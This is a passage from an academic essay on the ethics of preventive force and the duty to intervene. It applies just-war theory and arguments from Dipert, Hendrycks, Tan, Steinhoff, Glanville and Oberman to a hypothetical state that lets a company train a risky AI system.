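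Dipert suggests that a government's evidence should be about 90% reliable before it strikes first. He bases this on computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or attack. Some strategies struck first when the opponent was about to attack, but sometimes did so by mistake. With certain settings, these strategies led to less total destruction than simple retaliation, but destruction increased for both sides once mistaken strikes rose much above 10%. Dipert admits that the 90% figure is highly sensitive to the payoffs he chose. The model is also very different from real preventive wars, which are not repeated thousands of times.

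Critics worry more about how governments would use such a permission. David Luban, whom Dipert quotes, fears that it would make wars "frequent and too routine". Jeff McMahan would allow preventive war in rare cases, but notes that states are bad at reading their adversaries' intentions. Both concerns have some historical support. In 1953, Eisenhower rejected an attack on the Soviet Union, which had just acquired the hydrogen bomb. Several of his advisers wrongly believed that the Soviets could not be deterred.

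Dipert's answer to such mistakes is that a government should try to persuade other countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, because failing to persuade them is a sign that its evidence is poor. This is sensible advice, but his own example shows how little protection it gives. Of the Iraq war in 2003, he writes that support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to meet this condition. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. (Dipert doesn't think the war met his whole test, because the evidence of nuclear and biological weapons was too weak.)

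D's case falls well short of Dipert's standard, which rules out preventive war on evidence that an attack is only "somewhat likely". Nobody in S plans to attack anyone, and if the evaluators put the chance of disaster at 5%, they think it will probably not happen. A defender of the strike could reply that D wrongs people by exposing them to the risk, whatever happens later. On this view, B needs to be 90% sure that the 5% risk is real, not 90% sure of a disaster. This reply has some force, since we stop drunk drivers even though most of them would get home safely. But we do so by taking away their keys rather than by using lethal force.

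### Making states answer for their claims

The invasion of Iraq also shaped Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, which would allow some preventive force without leaving each government to judge its own case. A state that wants to strike first would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then put its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the facts afterwards. If its claims proved false or its force disproportionate, it would face sanctions, which might include paying compensation. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the state could place the money in escrow beforehand so that it couldn't refuse to pay.

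States that oppose action also have to answer for what they said, and they too face sanctions if they blocked a strike and the review finds that the danger was real. A state that can't get the Council's approval could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks before and after a strike.

The main advantage of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme is that it makes lying and carelessness expensive. If B had to deposit $20 billion before it could bomb D, it would probably check the evaluation more carefully. The fallback coalition is harder to accept. Many governments would see it as a way for Western states and their allies to escape the veto. Most lawyers also read the Charter as prohibiting an attack even if the coalition approved it, so the scheme would require changing the law or being willing to break it.

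AI would also make the review harder. Inspectors can search a country for missiles and report that there are none, but if B destroys D's system and no disaster follows, that doesn't show whether the system was dangerous. Reviewers could check whether the system existed and whether the evaluators tested it properly, and might even test a surviving copy. But an estimate of a 5% chance of disaster can be sound even if the disaster would never have happened, so reviewers would have to judge B by the quality of its evidence. They would have to judge the states that opposed the strike the same way. Otherwise, those states would escape blame 95% of the time, whatever their reasons.

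### Predicting sabotage and justifying it

States might attack AI projects out of fear of losing ground, whether or not they have any right to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state may be able to dominate its rivals if it succeeds, and it endangers them if it loses control of the system. Its rivals therefore have a motive to disable the project before it is finished, starting with espionage and covert sabotage and, in the extreme, physically attacking data centres. Each state, knowing this, has reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

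This is a prediction about what states will do, and the historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them. These cases suggest that S would be in more danger of attack if it were a weak country than if it were a superpower.

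To keep fear from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states make clear in advance which activities would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

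Critics doubted that such a standoff would be stable. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered several of them with his colleague Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). By their account, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. They also argued that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether any country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

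Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. They also say that the danger of premature attack comes from the race itself, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce that danger. Their point about warnings and inspections is fair, but a state that prepares to sabotage its rivals also gives them a new reason for fear, and they can't easily tell whether it is preparing a limited attack or a larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

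In the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja go beyond prediction. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it can be self-defence, that other states could consider a bid for dominance an act of war, and that norms will come to accept disruption as people grasp what is at stake. None of this follows from the prediction. People in the eighteenth century could predict that an insulted gentleman would fight a duel and that his friends would approve, but that didn't make duelling right. Article 2(4) also prohibits threatening force that would be unlawful to use.

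Their argument from self-defence is better than their argument from changing norms, but it applies only partly to S. S is letting a company take a risk, not trying to dominate anyone, so B would have to base its self-defence claim on the danger of losing control. The strength of that claim would depend on how large the danger is.

### Force under a treaty

Abecassis has since helped to write a different proposal, a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If there is credible evidence of a hidden project, an executive council, initially the United States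 and China, can call for an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

Article XII of the draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who is trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of its rules, including those outside the treaty. These actions may include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, they are a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use them to change a regime or take territory. The state must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The council then reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

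This is a large improvement on sabotage by whoever feels threatened, because states would know the rules and could avoid attack by following them. The review is weaker than the one Buchanan and Keohane proposed, since an American or Chinese strike would be reviewed by a council that includes the attacker. The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter and say self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But the treaty couldn't create a new exception to the ban on force, because under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties.

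The draft is easier to justify morally when used against states that join it, because they would have agreed in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* had already considered advance commitments as a supplement to the Security Council. A state that has never signed the draft, which may be true of S, has made no such agreement, so its attackers would need another justification for the strike.

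Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, makes the moral case for this kind of enforcement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote it after someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban, and some opponents claimed that this encouraged attacks on AI companies. He answers that lawful force is predictable and that people can avoid it by learning and obeying the rules, whereas nobody can live safely among individuals who each decide whom to attack.

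He also argues that individual violence wouldn't work. If one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Only a worldwide ban could stop superintelligence, and only governments could enforce one. If a state defied the ban after a clear warning, he would accept a conventional strike on its data centre, even if that state had nuclear weapons.

A reader of the essay objected that states are not always predictable or lawful, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the king had broken. The reader is right about states, but that doesn't make private attacks more effective or less frightening. Since states can act unlawfully, a strike isn't lawful merely because a government carries it out. Yudkowsky's argument about effectiveness also counts against governments that act alone. If B bombs D while developers in three other countries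 continue their work, B has killed people and gained only a short delay. A strike makes much more sense when it enforces a ban that nearly everyone else is keeping, but no such ban exists.

### Is a strike proportionate?

Suppose the evaluators put the chance that D's system kills a million people at 5%, which amounts to 50,000 expected deaths. B's strike would certainly stop D, but it would kill 200 people and have a 2% chance of starting a war that kills 500,000. The strike would therefore cause 200 + 10,000 = 10,200 expected deaths.

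By this reckoning B saves far more lives than it takes. The strike comes out ahead as long as the chance of disaster is above about 1%, since 1.02% of a million is 10,200. If it would work only half the time, the chance of disaster has to be above about 2%. These margins look comfortable, but modest changes in the assumptions can remove them:

| Assumption | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused |
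|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 50,000 | 10,200 |
| The strike works half the time | 25,000 | 10,200 |
| The true risk is 0.5%, as D's engineers might say | 5,000 | 10,200 |
| A halt to chip deliveries would already cut the risk to 1% | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| The chance of war is 10% | 50,000 | 50,200 |

The chip halt shows why the last-resort requirement matters even to someone who cares only about saving lives. B has to compare the strike with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If A can remove most of the danger without killing anyone, the strike kills more people than it saves.

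The sum also treats all deaths alike. B would itself kill the 200 with certainty, whereas D's system will probably kill nobody. If the cleaner and the family across the road have not forfeited their right not to be killed, B can't justify killing them by showing that the expected number of deaths is slightly lower. People disagree about how much greater the harm prevented must be. Some might accept a ratio of five to one, but that falls to about two and a half to one if the strike works half the time.

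The 5% risk is also uncertain. It may be the evaluators' average of possibilities ranging from nearly nothing to 10% or more, in which case an inspection could be worth more than a strike, because B might learn from it which possibility is true. The calculation also leaves out the medicines and other benefits D's system might have brought, and what other governments would learn from B's example. If ten of them later bomb foreign laboratories on weaker evidence, B's strike will have led to far more than 10,200 deaths. Given the evidence in D's case, and with milder measures still untried, B is not permitted to carry out the strike.

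The possibility of extinction seems to change the answer completely. With about eight billion lives at stake, the same strike would save more lives on average than it took even if the chance of extinction were only about one in 800,000. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. At today's population, that is an average of 24,000 deaths, so the calculation would favour bombing a laboratory whose risk Compton would have accepted. Perhaps he accepted too much, but nobody can measure risks this small for a technology with no record of disasters, and almost any government could claim that a rival's laboratory poses one. A war between nuclear powers might also kill far more than 500,000 people. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more the calculation depends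 on guesses about tiny probabilities, and the less B can rely on it to justify killing anyone.

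## Does a permission to intervene imply a duty?

B may not bomb D's data centre on the evidence it has, so the question of whether it must do so doesn't arise. But A may stop selling chips to D, because D has no right to them, so at least one form of outside intervention to stop D is permissible. If whatever is permissible here is also required, A must stop selling them.

Some scholars have argued for more than thirty years that customary international law is coming to allow, or even require, armed humanitarian intervention. But according to Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026), international law still doesn't permit it, so a duty to use force would have to be moral rather than legal.

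### Two acceptable options

We can picture standard deontic logic as a list of the options open to someone, with the unacceptable ones crossed out. An act is permitted if it is part of at least one remaining option, and required if it is part of all of them. Suppose A has two options, to halt its deliveries (h) or to continue them (¬h), and both are acceptable. Then P(h) is true, because A halts in one of the acceptable options, but O(h) is false, because A doesn't halt in the other. This counterexample to the inference from permission to duty doesn't depend on danger to the agent, unlike the case of the swimmer above the weir, who was excused by the danger to her own life.

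To get from P(h), that A may halt the deliveries, to O(h), that A must halt them, we need the premise that it is wrong for A not to halt them, ¬P(¬h). But given how deontic logic defines permission, ¬P(¬h) is equivalent to O(h), so the missing premise is the conclusion itself. Anyone who could prove it would not need the permission premise, P(h), to show that A must halt the deliveries.

A permission to intervene might still be good evidence of a duty to do so. Someone who infers the duty from the permission could argue that, in cases of mass harm, whatever makes intervention permissible also makes it wrong to stand by.

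Comparing A with C gives some reason to doubt the evidence. C is permitted to stop trading with S, just as A is permitted to stop selling chips to D. But C has little that S or D needs, so its embargo would protect nobody, and hardly anyone would say that C has a duty to impose one. If A has a duty, it must come from something other than the permission, since C has that too.

### Losing a claim

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several relations that people call "rights". If I have a *claim* that you not punch me, you have a duty to me not to do so. If you have a *liberty* to punch me, that means only that you have no such duty. *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?* (Steinhoff 2016) uses the example of two people who agree to box. Each loses the claim not to be punched by the other and gains a liberty to punch the other. Neither has a duty to land a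 punch, and each may prevent the other from landing one by knocking him out first.

S normally has a claim that B not interfere on its territory. If S loses that claim, B no longer has a duty to S to stay out, so B has a liberty to go in. In Hohfeld's scheme, nothing more follows. A duty to go in would have to be owed to other people, such as those in C whom D endangers, and we can't infer what claims they have against B from the fact that S has lost its claim.

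James Pattison, a political theorist who wrote a 2010 book on who should intervene, calls the duty to intervene "a logical corollary of the right to intervene". Steinhoff replies that Hohfeld's framework has no such corollary, and that anyone using another framework should name it. He is right, but a moral argument might still show that the right implies a duty.

### Grave enough to override sovereignty

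The best-known attempt to derive a duty to intervene from a permission is the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan's *The Duty to Protect* (2006). Tan asks whether being permissible is enough to make an intervention obligatory. In a passage that both Glanville and Steinhoff quote, he argues that if violations are bad enough to override a state's sovereignty, their severity "should also impose an obligation on other states".

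The argument is attractive because sovereignty is hard to override. If the killing is terrible enough to justify sending an army across a border, a government's unwillingness to intervene seems a weak reason not to.

But a danger can be grave enough to outweigh S's objections without outweighing S's and the intervener's together. Suppose, artificially, that we could score these reasons. S's claim to be left alone counts for 50 and the danger for 60, so intervention is permissible. The intervener also has its own reasons for staying at home, such as the lives of its soldiers, and these count for 40. It may choose to bear those losses, so they don't make intervening wrong, but they do give it an excuse not to intervene. Intervention would be required only if the danger counted for more than 90, so at 60 the intervener may act but need not. Tan's inference is safe when a danger far exceeds both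 thresholds, but a danger that passes the lower one may not pass the higher.

Davidovic (2008), in *Are Humanitarian Military Interventions Obligatory?*, reaches Tan's conclusion in more steps. She argues that every permissible intervention is also minimally decent, that minimally decent acts are obligatory, and that a state must perform them to be just. Her first claim is doubtful, because minimal decency is the least we can expect of anyone, and some permissible acts, such as swimming out above a weir to rescue someone, go far beyond it.

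In *All or nothing*, Dobos and Coady (2014) reject the idea that every armed humanitarian intervention is either forbidden or required. They allow that intervention may stop being optional when the intervening state's own citizens overwhelmingly support or oppose it, but the government would then owe the duty at least partly to its own voters.

Tan's argument also depends on which measure we have in mind, because some permissions reveal much more about the danger than others.

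| Measure | Why it would be permissible | What the permission shows about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A stops selling chips to D | D has no claim to them | Nothing, since A could stop because its own laboratories want the chips |
| B suspends a trade agreement with S | S has breached a duty to B | That it was serious enough for S to have had to act |
| B bombs D's data centre | The danger outweighs the rights of the innocent people whom B would kill | That it is enormous |

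A strike on D would be permissible only if something dreadful were likely to happen without it, but A is free to choose its customers whether or not there is any such danger. The argument from severity is therefore least useful for refusing a customer, which is the one measure A plainly may take, and most useful for a strike, which hardly ever passes the tests.

### Overridden or forfeited?

Steinhoff also accuses Tan of confusing forfeited rights with overridden ones. Tan writes that sovereignty is overridden, but he has just said that the offending state "forfeits its claim to sovereignty". If you can stop a murderer only by breaking his arm, he has forfeited his right that you not break it, and you owe him nothing afterwards. If you break an innocent person's arm to save ten others, you may be justified, but you have infringed a right she still had, and you owe her compensation.

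The two accounts explain the permission differently, and this affects whether it implies a duty. If the danger overrides S's sovereignty, it must be a weighty reason to intervene, and Tan can ask why it doesn't also require A to do so. If S has forfeited its sovereignty, outsiders may interfere because of S's own conduct. A is not responsible for that conduct, and it isn't clear why it would give A a duty.

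Tan recognises that a duty to intervene takes away an outside state's freedom to stay out, even though that state has done nothing to forfeit it. He argues that the need to protect human rights, rather than the offence, removes the offender's sovereignty and also compels outsiders to act. Steinhoff replies that if the victims' need were enough to remove a state's sovereignty, other countries would be allowed to force a neutral state to intervene whenever the victims needed it to. Tan says there is no need to attack the neutral state. Steinhoff points out that there could be, and that forcing it would still be wrong.

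To show this, Steinhoff imagines that Jack throws a child into a dangerous river while Jill and Bill stand by. Only Jill can swim, and she might drown trying to save the child. Bill has a gun. The child will die unless Bill forces Jill into the water, but Steinhoff thinks this would obviously violate her rights. If Jack could swim, Bill could force him in without violating his rights. The child's need is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what Jack did.

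This seems right about forfeiture, but it shows less about duties than it may appear to. The river is dangerous enough to excuse Jill by itself. Suppose instead that the water is waist-deep and slow. Then Jill has to wade in, and she does wrong if she refuses, even if Bill still shouldn't point a gun at her. (There are many duties that nobody may enforce at gunpoint.)

Tan could therefore give up the idea that a single fact must explain both the permission and the duty. He could say that Jack's offence explains why Bill may force Jack into the water, while the child's need, and the ease with which Jill can meet it, explain why she must go in. This is probably his best answer, but he could then no longer infer the duty from the permission, because the two would have separate sources and only happen to occur together. In A's case, if anything obliges A to act, it would be the danger to people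 whom A could protect, not S's failure to control D.

### What S loses by being reckless

Jack threw the child in on purpose, whereas the government of S is only letting D take a risk. Can a state forfeit its claim against interference through recklessness alone?

Steinhoff's account of forfeiture doesn't require wickedness. He holds that a man who attacks you because he mistakenly thinks you are about to kill him has forfeited his right to life, although he doesn't deserve to die. If he is right, S can't rely on its good intentions or its honest faith in D's engineers. But the mistaken attacker is about to kill you, while D's system will probably kill nobody.

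Suppose a man stores forty cans of petrol beside the boiler in the shared cellar of a block of flats. He knows they are dangerous and won't move them. His neighbours may break his padlock and carry the cans outside, and they don't owe him a new padlock, even if the petrol would never have caught fire. So it does seem possible to forfeit a claim through recklessness, but he has forfeited only his claim against reasonable steps that are needed to remove the danger. His neighbours may not shoot him, and his lodger, who knew nothing about the petrol, has forfeited nothing.

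S plausibly forfeited its moral claim to keep inspectors away from D when it read the evaluation and did nothing, though in law they still need its consent. Steinhoff's test of compensation gives the same result. If B suspends a trade agreement until S admits inspectors, and they then find D's system harmless, B doesn't seem to owe the government of S anything for the lost trade, since S could have avoided the loss by admitting them sooner. S's exporters have a better complaint, perhaps against their own government. If B had bombed the data centre, it would owe a great deal to the cleaner's family even if the system had been as dangerous as the evaluators feared, because S could not forfeit her rights.

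All of this depends on the evaluators being credible. If the only evidence of petrol came from a neighbour who had long wanted the man's storage space, the others should look through the keyhole before breaking the lock. Even if S completely forfeited its right against intervention, A and B would gain only a liberty to intervene, not a duty.

### Who has to prove what?

A supporter of the duty may argue that we should accept it unless opponents can show otherwise. Steinhoff says that Pattison and the philosopher John Lango both put the burden of proof on those who deny that a right to intervene implies a duty. Pattison also asks us to consider the alternative view, that states did nothing wrong when they failed to tackle the genocide in Rwanda.

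Steinhoff calls this a false choice. A government that declines to send troops can still try other ways to stop the killing, so we can blame the governments of 1994 for doing so little without claiming that each of them had to go to war. The reply is sound, but it doesn't help A, because stopping the chip deliveries is one of those other ways.

He also argues that the law suggests the opposite burden. Many Western legal systems let people harm an innocent person as the lesser evil, but he says none requires it. This is some evidence of what most people believe about harming the innocent, but weaker evidence about duties in general, because legislators leave many moral duties unenforced. English law, for example, has no general duty to rescue strangers, yet few people in England think it acceptable to watch a toddler drown in a paddling pool.

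Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, explains more carefully who has to prove what. We must presume that we have to fulfil a *prima facie* obligation, roughly what other philosophers call a pro tanto duty, unless we can prove otherwise. But the prohibition on gravely harming people is more stringent, so the burden of proof moves to anyone who proposes to use military force. They need "clear and convincing evidence" that using it would meet the conditions of just cause, last resort and proportion, and that they won't intentionally harm noncombatants. Lango compares this to the insanity defence in American federal courts, where the accused has to prove that he was insane.

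On this account, B would have to prove nearly everything before it could bomb D. A would have to prove much less to halt its deliveries, because halting them inflicts no grievous harm. If A has a prima facie obligation to prevent mass deaths, its trade minister must justify continuing to sell.

Lango's presumption applies only if we already have an obligation, and the question is whether A has one. The trade minister could just as easily insist that those who want to restrict trade should prove their case. A rule about the burden of proof can settle a dispute when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced, but it can't replace those arguments.

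### Must Robert shoot?

Steinhoff gives another example against the view that a right to intervene implies a duty. Joan is about to shoot Paul dead because she dislikes his nose. Robert can save Paul at no risk to himself, but only by killing Joan. She has forfeited her right not to be killed by Robert, so he may kill her. If permission implied duty, he would also be obligated to kill her.

Steinhoff finds that extremely dubious. Many Western states excuse people from military service if they are absolutely opposed to killing. If we accept such exemptions, we can hardly tell Robert that he must kill Joan if he is a pacifist. A strong aversion to killing might even be enough to excuse him. Steinhoff concludes that Tan, Pattison and Lango must give up either their view or the right to conscientious objection. Laurie Calhoun goes further, arguing that if the unintended killing of bystanders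 in war is permissible, pacifism must be too, and that resorting to deadly force is therefore never obligatory.

Conscientious objection is fairly weak evidence here. An army can excuse an objector because somebody else will take his place, but nobody can take Robert's. Some states also excuse objectors only if they do civilian service instead, which suggests objectors still owe something. And a legislature may decide that forcing a man to kill is cruel without deciding that his refusal is right. Paul might still reasonably think Robert had wronged him by letting him die.

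Tan could also reply that a government, unlike Robert, can send volunteers who have no objection to fighting, so it can't plead a personal horror of killing. The remaining objections are separate ones, about the soldiers' lives and the innocent people they would kill.

Still, reasonable people agree that Robert may shoot but disagree about whether he must, so the permission can't determine whether he has a duty.

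Suppose that Robert can save Paul by pressing a button that locks the door between him and Joan. Robert clearly has to press it, and his dislike of killing is no excuse, because locking the door kills no one. Joan's forfeiture is also irrelevant, since she never had a claim to an open door. A's position is much closer to this than to the original case. A can withhold chips to which D has no claim, and a government would have no conscientious objection to ending their export.

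### Duties that pass to outsiders

Glanville doesn't think a duty follows automatically from a permission. He first considers two other arguments for a duty to intervene. Some say atrocities abroad threaten everyone's security through refugees, smuggling and terrorism, but he objects that powerful states had little to fear from the genocide in Rwanda. Others say we are all injured or diminished when we let such things happen, a claim he finds appealing but admits he doesn't understand.

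Glanville prefers to start from human rights, following the American philosopher Henry Shue. Shue holds that basic rights create duties to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived of it, and to help those who have been. Like the 2001 commission after him, he gives the primary duty of protection to a person's own state, and holds that outsiders have "default duties" when that state fails to protect them. Glanville also cites James Nickel, who holds that a right doesn't vanish when someone systematically violates it, and that responsibility may shift towards others.

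Outsiders can fulfil a default duty by condemning violations, applying diplomatic pressure or imposing sanctions. In Glanville's view, armed intervention becomes obligatory when it is a permissible last resort, because it is then the only effective way to protect people.

The permission matters in this argument because it affects what the cyclist's duty to save the boy requires. If she weren't allowed to break the gate, she would have to look for another way to reach him. If she may break it and there is no other way, her duty requires her to break it. Glanville likewise starts with outsiders' duty to protect and then asks whether they may intervene, so he isn't trying to derive a duty from a permission.

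Steinhoff objects that Pattison, who like Glanville appeals to Shue, starts by assuming the point in dispute. The objection applies equally to Glanville. If we are asking whether outsiders have a duty to protect people, we can't assume that people's rights give outsiders such a duty. Your right to life clearly requires everyone not to kill you, but it is much less clear that it requires everyone to stop someone else from killing you.

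Shue's defenders could say that a right is supposed to be a guarantee, and that a right to life would guarantee very little if nobody had to protect it. That is a good reason to want somebody to have the duty, but it doesn't show that anyone outside S already has it. Plenty of things would be more valuable to us if foreigners had to secure them, and foreigners don't have a duty to secure them all.

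Glanville has a better answer, relying on the ordinary duty of rescue instead of Shue's general theory. Suppose the boy fell into the canal on a school outing, and the teacher in charge is asleep. The cyclist must throw the boy the lifebelt. She would have had to do so even if there had never been a teacher, so her duty wasn't passed to her by him. The teacher's failure matters because it leaves the boy in danger. If he were already wading in with the lifebelt, she could cycle on.

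This answer doesn't rely on a duty that Steinhoff rejects. He rejects any original duty to save strangers at considerable sacrifice, but not a duty to help when helping demands little. An original duty is one that exists before any promise or contract. Glanville also accepts limits on what a state must bear for foreigners, so on measures that demand little and kill nobody, the two have much less to disagree about than their conclusions suggest.

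The duty of rescue also applies to D more easily than the 2005 doctrine does. The cyclist has a duty to help if the boy is in serious danger and the person responsible for him isn't helping, even if the boy isn't the victim of a crime and hasn't yet gone under.

AI also makes the argument from security that Glanville set aside relevant again. The killers in Rwanda did not threaten people in Washington or Paris, but D's system may kill people in A, B and C. Even Steinhoff accepts that governments have special duties to their own citizens. If A's government could make its own people much safer by refusing an export licence, it may have a duty to them to refuse it, whatever it owes to people in C.

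### Chips instead of bombs

It is easier to show that A must stop delivering chips than that anyone must go to war. The Broker's *Humanitarian intervention the elephant in the room* treats military action as the hardest case of a duty to protect, and most of Steinhoff's objections concern what makes it hard. A can stop selling chips without shooting Joan, ordering soldiers to their deaths or killing a cleaner.

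But these features make the duty easier to establish without making it easier to infer from the permission. A was already free to stop selling chips before D began training, when nobody would have said it had to, and only the danger has changed since then.

Suppose, as before, that D's system has a 5% chance of killing a million people and that a halt would cut this to 1%. By giving up some sales, A would prevent 40,000 deaths on average. That is a reason to think it would be wrong for A not to intervene, whereas the permission alone is not. If the sales are a small part of A's economy, it is hard to see how A could justify refusing.

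A may also have a stronger duty than a rescuer's. Pattison borrows an argument from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who holds that we are all implicated in a global order that produces humanitarian crises, and so must help to end them. Steinhoff objects that the causal claim is doubtful, that citizens aren't automatically responsible for what their states do, and that being implicated in a harm doesn't by itself create a duty to remedy it. These objections may well succeed against a claim about everyone, but A's contribution is more specific, because D trains its system on A's chips. If A keeps selling them after reading the evaluation, it is more like a dealer who keeps delivering petrol to the man with the cellar than like a passer-by.

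Steinhoff tests whether someone had a duty to act by asking whether they would owe compensation for failing to do so. Mercenaries who signed a contract to protect a minority and then stayed away would owe its members compensation. A passer-by who let a stranger die because the rescue would have meant losing her arm would owe nothing. If A went on selling and D's system then killed people, the survivors could fairly demand compensation from A. They could hardly demand it from C for having kept up its small trade with S. By Steinhoff's own test, A seems to have a duty that C lacks.

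So Glanville's argument holds if it rests on the duty of rescue. An outsider does wrong if it does nothing when it could greatly reduce a grave danger by permissible means that involve little sacrifice and do no serious harm to innocent people. The arguments from severity and from the burden of proof add little, and what S has forfeited affects only which means are permissible. The same reasoning would require B to press S to admit inspectors, if doing so involves little sacrifice for B and has a fair chance of working, but it wouldn't require B to bomb anyone.

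A's duty as a rescuer depends on whether halting the deliveries would have an effect. If D could buy equally good chips elsewhere within a month, the halt would protect hardly anyone. A would still have a reason not to supply the chips itself, just as each of the two managers has a reason not to poison the river even though the other's factory could poison it alone. But refusing would only keep A from contributing to the harm, so A would have to look for another way to protect people.

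## Can a costly intervention be optional?

The swimmer above the weir may choose whether to attempt a rescue, because nobody can demand one that might kill her. In *The Myth of the Optional War* (2015), probably the best modern argument that permissible wars are required, the philosopher Kieran Oberman rejects the natural view that states have the same choice. On that view, a state that carries out a costly intervention is admirable, but a state that refuses does no wrong. Jewish law has long distinguished optional wars from commanded ones, and Zohar (1996), in *Can a War be Morally 'Optional'?*, considered the idea of an optional war in both rabbinic thought and Western moral philosophy.

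### Other people's sacrifices

Oberman's argument depends on the fact that a government, unlike the swimmer, makes its sacrifices with other people's lives and money.

Suppose a swimming instructor and her pupil see a boy drowning in a river. If the boy is just above the weir, the instructor may not order the pupil in, because the pupil has no duty to risk drowning. If the boy is in the shallows, the pupil ought to wade in, and the instructor would be wrong not to order it. Sending the pupil is never optional for the instructor, whatever the depth, because she wouldn't be the one going in.

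Applied to states, the argument has three premises (1, 2 and 4) and runs as follows:

1. When a state intervenes, it forces its own people to bear costs, such as taxes, lost jobs and danger to soldiers.
2. A state may force people to bear a cost for others' sake only if they already have a duty to bear it.
3. So if an intervention is permissible, the state's people have a duty to bear its costs.
4. If they have that duty, the state does wrong by not intervening.
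5. So a permissible intervention is also required.

The second premise is the *Cost Principle*. In *War and poverty*, Oberman (2017) supports it by pointing out that each of us has our own life to lead. If we can't expect a woman to make a grave sacrifice for strangers, it seems wrong for her government to force her to make it. A government may tax people to make them do their moderate duties to others, but it may not force them to do more.

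The fourth premise is less obvious than it looks, because people have many duties that no government has to help them fulfil, such as keeping promises to friends. But a citizen of A can't stop chip exports by herself. If she has a duty to help protect people from D, she can fulfil it only through her government, so a government that does nothing prevents her from fulfilling it.

Suppose that each of A's taxpayers has a duty to give up to $500 to protect people from D. If an intervention would cost each of them $300, A is both permitted and required to impose that cost. If it would cost each of them $900, A is not permitted to impose it. The permission and the duty have the same cost limit, so A never has a choice about whether to intervene.

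Oberman challenges the idea of a middle range, in which a danger is grave enough to permit intervention but not to require it. He argues that a government that intervened in this range would be accepting losses on behalf of people who have no duty to bear them. If he is right, such interventions are forbidden rather than optional.

Oberman's argument therefore doesn't show that states must intervene more often. Someone who thinks we owe strangers very little could accept all of it and conclude that nearly every costly intervention is wrong. In *War and poverty*, Oberman uses the principle to make war harder to justify. If a government may raise only a limited sum to help others, money spent on a war can't be spent on the poor. He reports that the best anti-poverty programmes could save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, while the United States spent $1.1 billion on intervening in Libya in 2011.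 At $4,000 per life, that sum would save 275,000 people, although the programmes probably couldn't have spent that much without the cost per life rising.

Oberman argues that an elected government's wide discretion over public money gives it the authority to decide, but does not make its decision just. A parliament may have the right to decide whether to go to war, so that others must respect its vote, and still decide wrongly.

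The Cost Principle covers only costs that a government imposes for others' sake. Taxing people to build a concert hall, which nobody has a duty to fund, would therefore not give the minister a counterexample, because the hall is supposed to benefit the taxpayers themselves. Oberman calls a war "altruistic" if its best justification is the protection of people other than those who pay for it, whatever its leaders' motives are. An intervention against D would be only partly altruistic, because D's system could kill people in A as well.

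### When people are willing to pay

Oberman claims only that there are no optional wars in realistic circumstances, according to *Bringing the myth to life*, a draft paper that challenges him. His principle allows at least one exception, an intervention in which only volunteers fight and only donors pay, because it limits what a state may force on people.

A popular war isn't an exception of this kind. Oberman points out that some citizens will always dissent, and the government forces them to pay too. He also thinks willing citizens aren't free to support whatever war they like. Suppose you are escaping from a burning building and find a baby and a caged parrot. Carrying either might kill you, so you may leave both. But if you decide to take the risk, you must take the baby, even if you would rather save the parrot. Similarly, citizens willing to pay for a war they have no duty to fund may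 have a duty to spend the money on reducing poverty instead, if that would do more good.

*Bringing the myth to life* accepts the Cost Principle for the sake of argument and offers three cases in which a war might still be optional.

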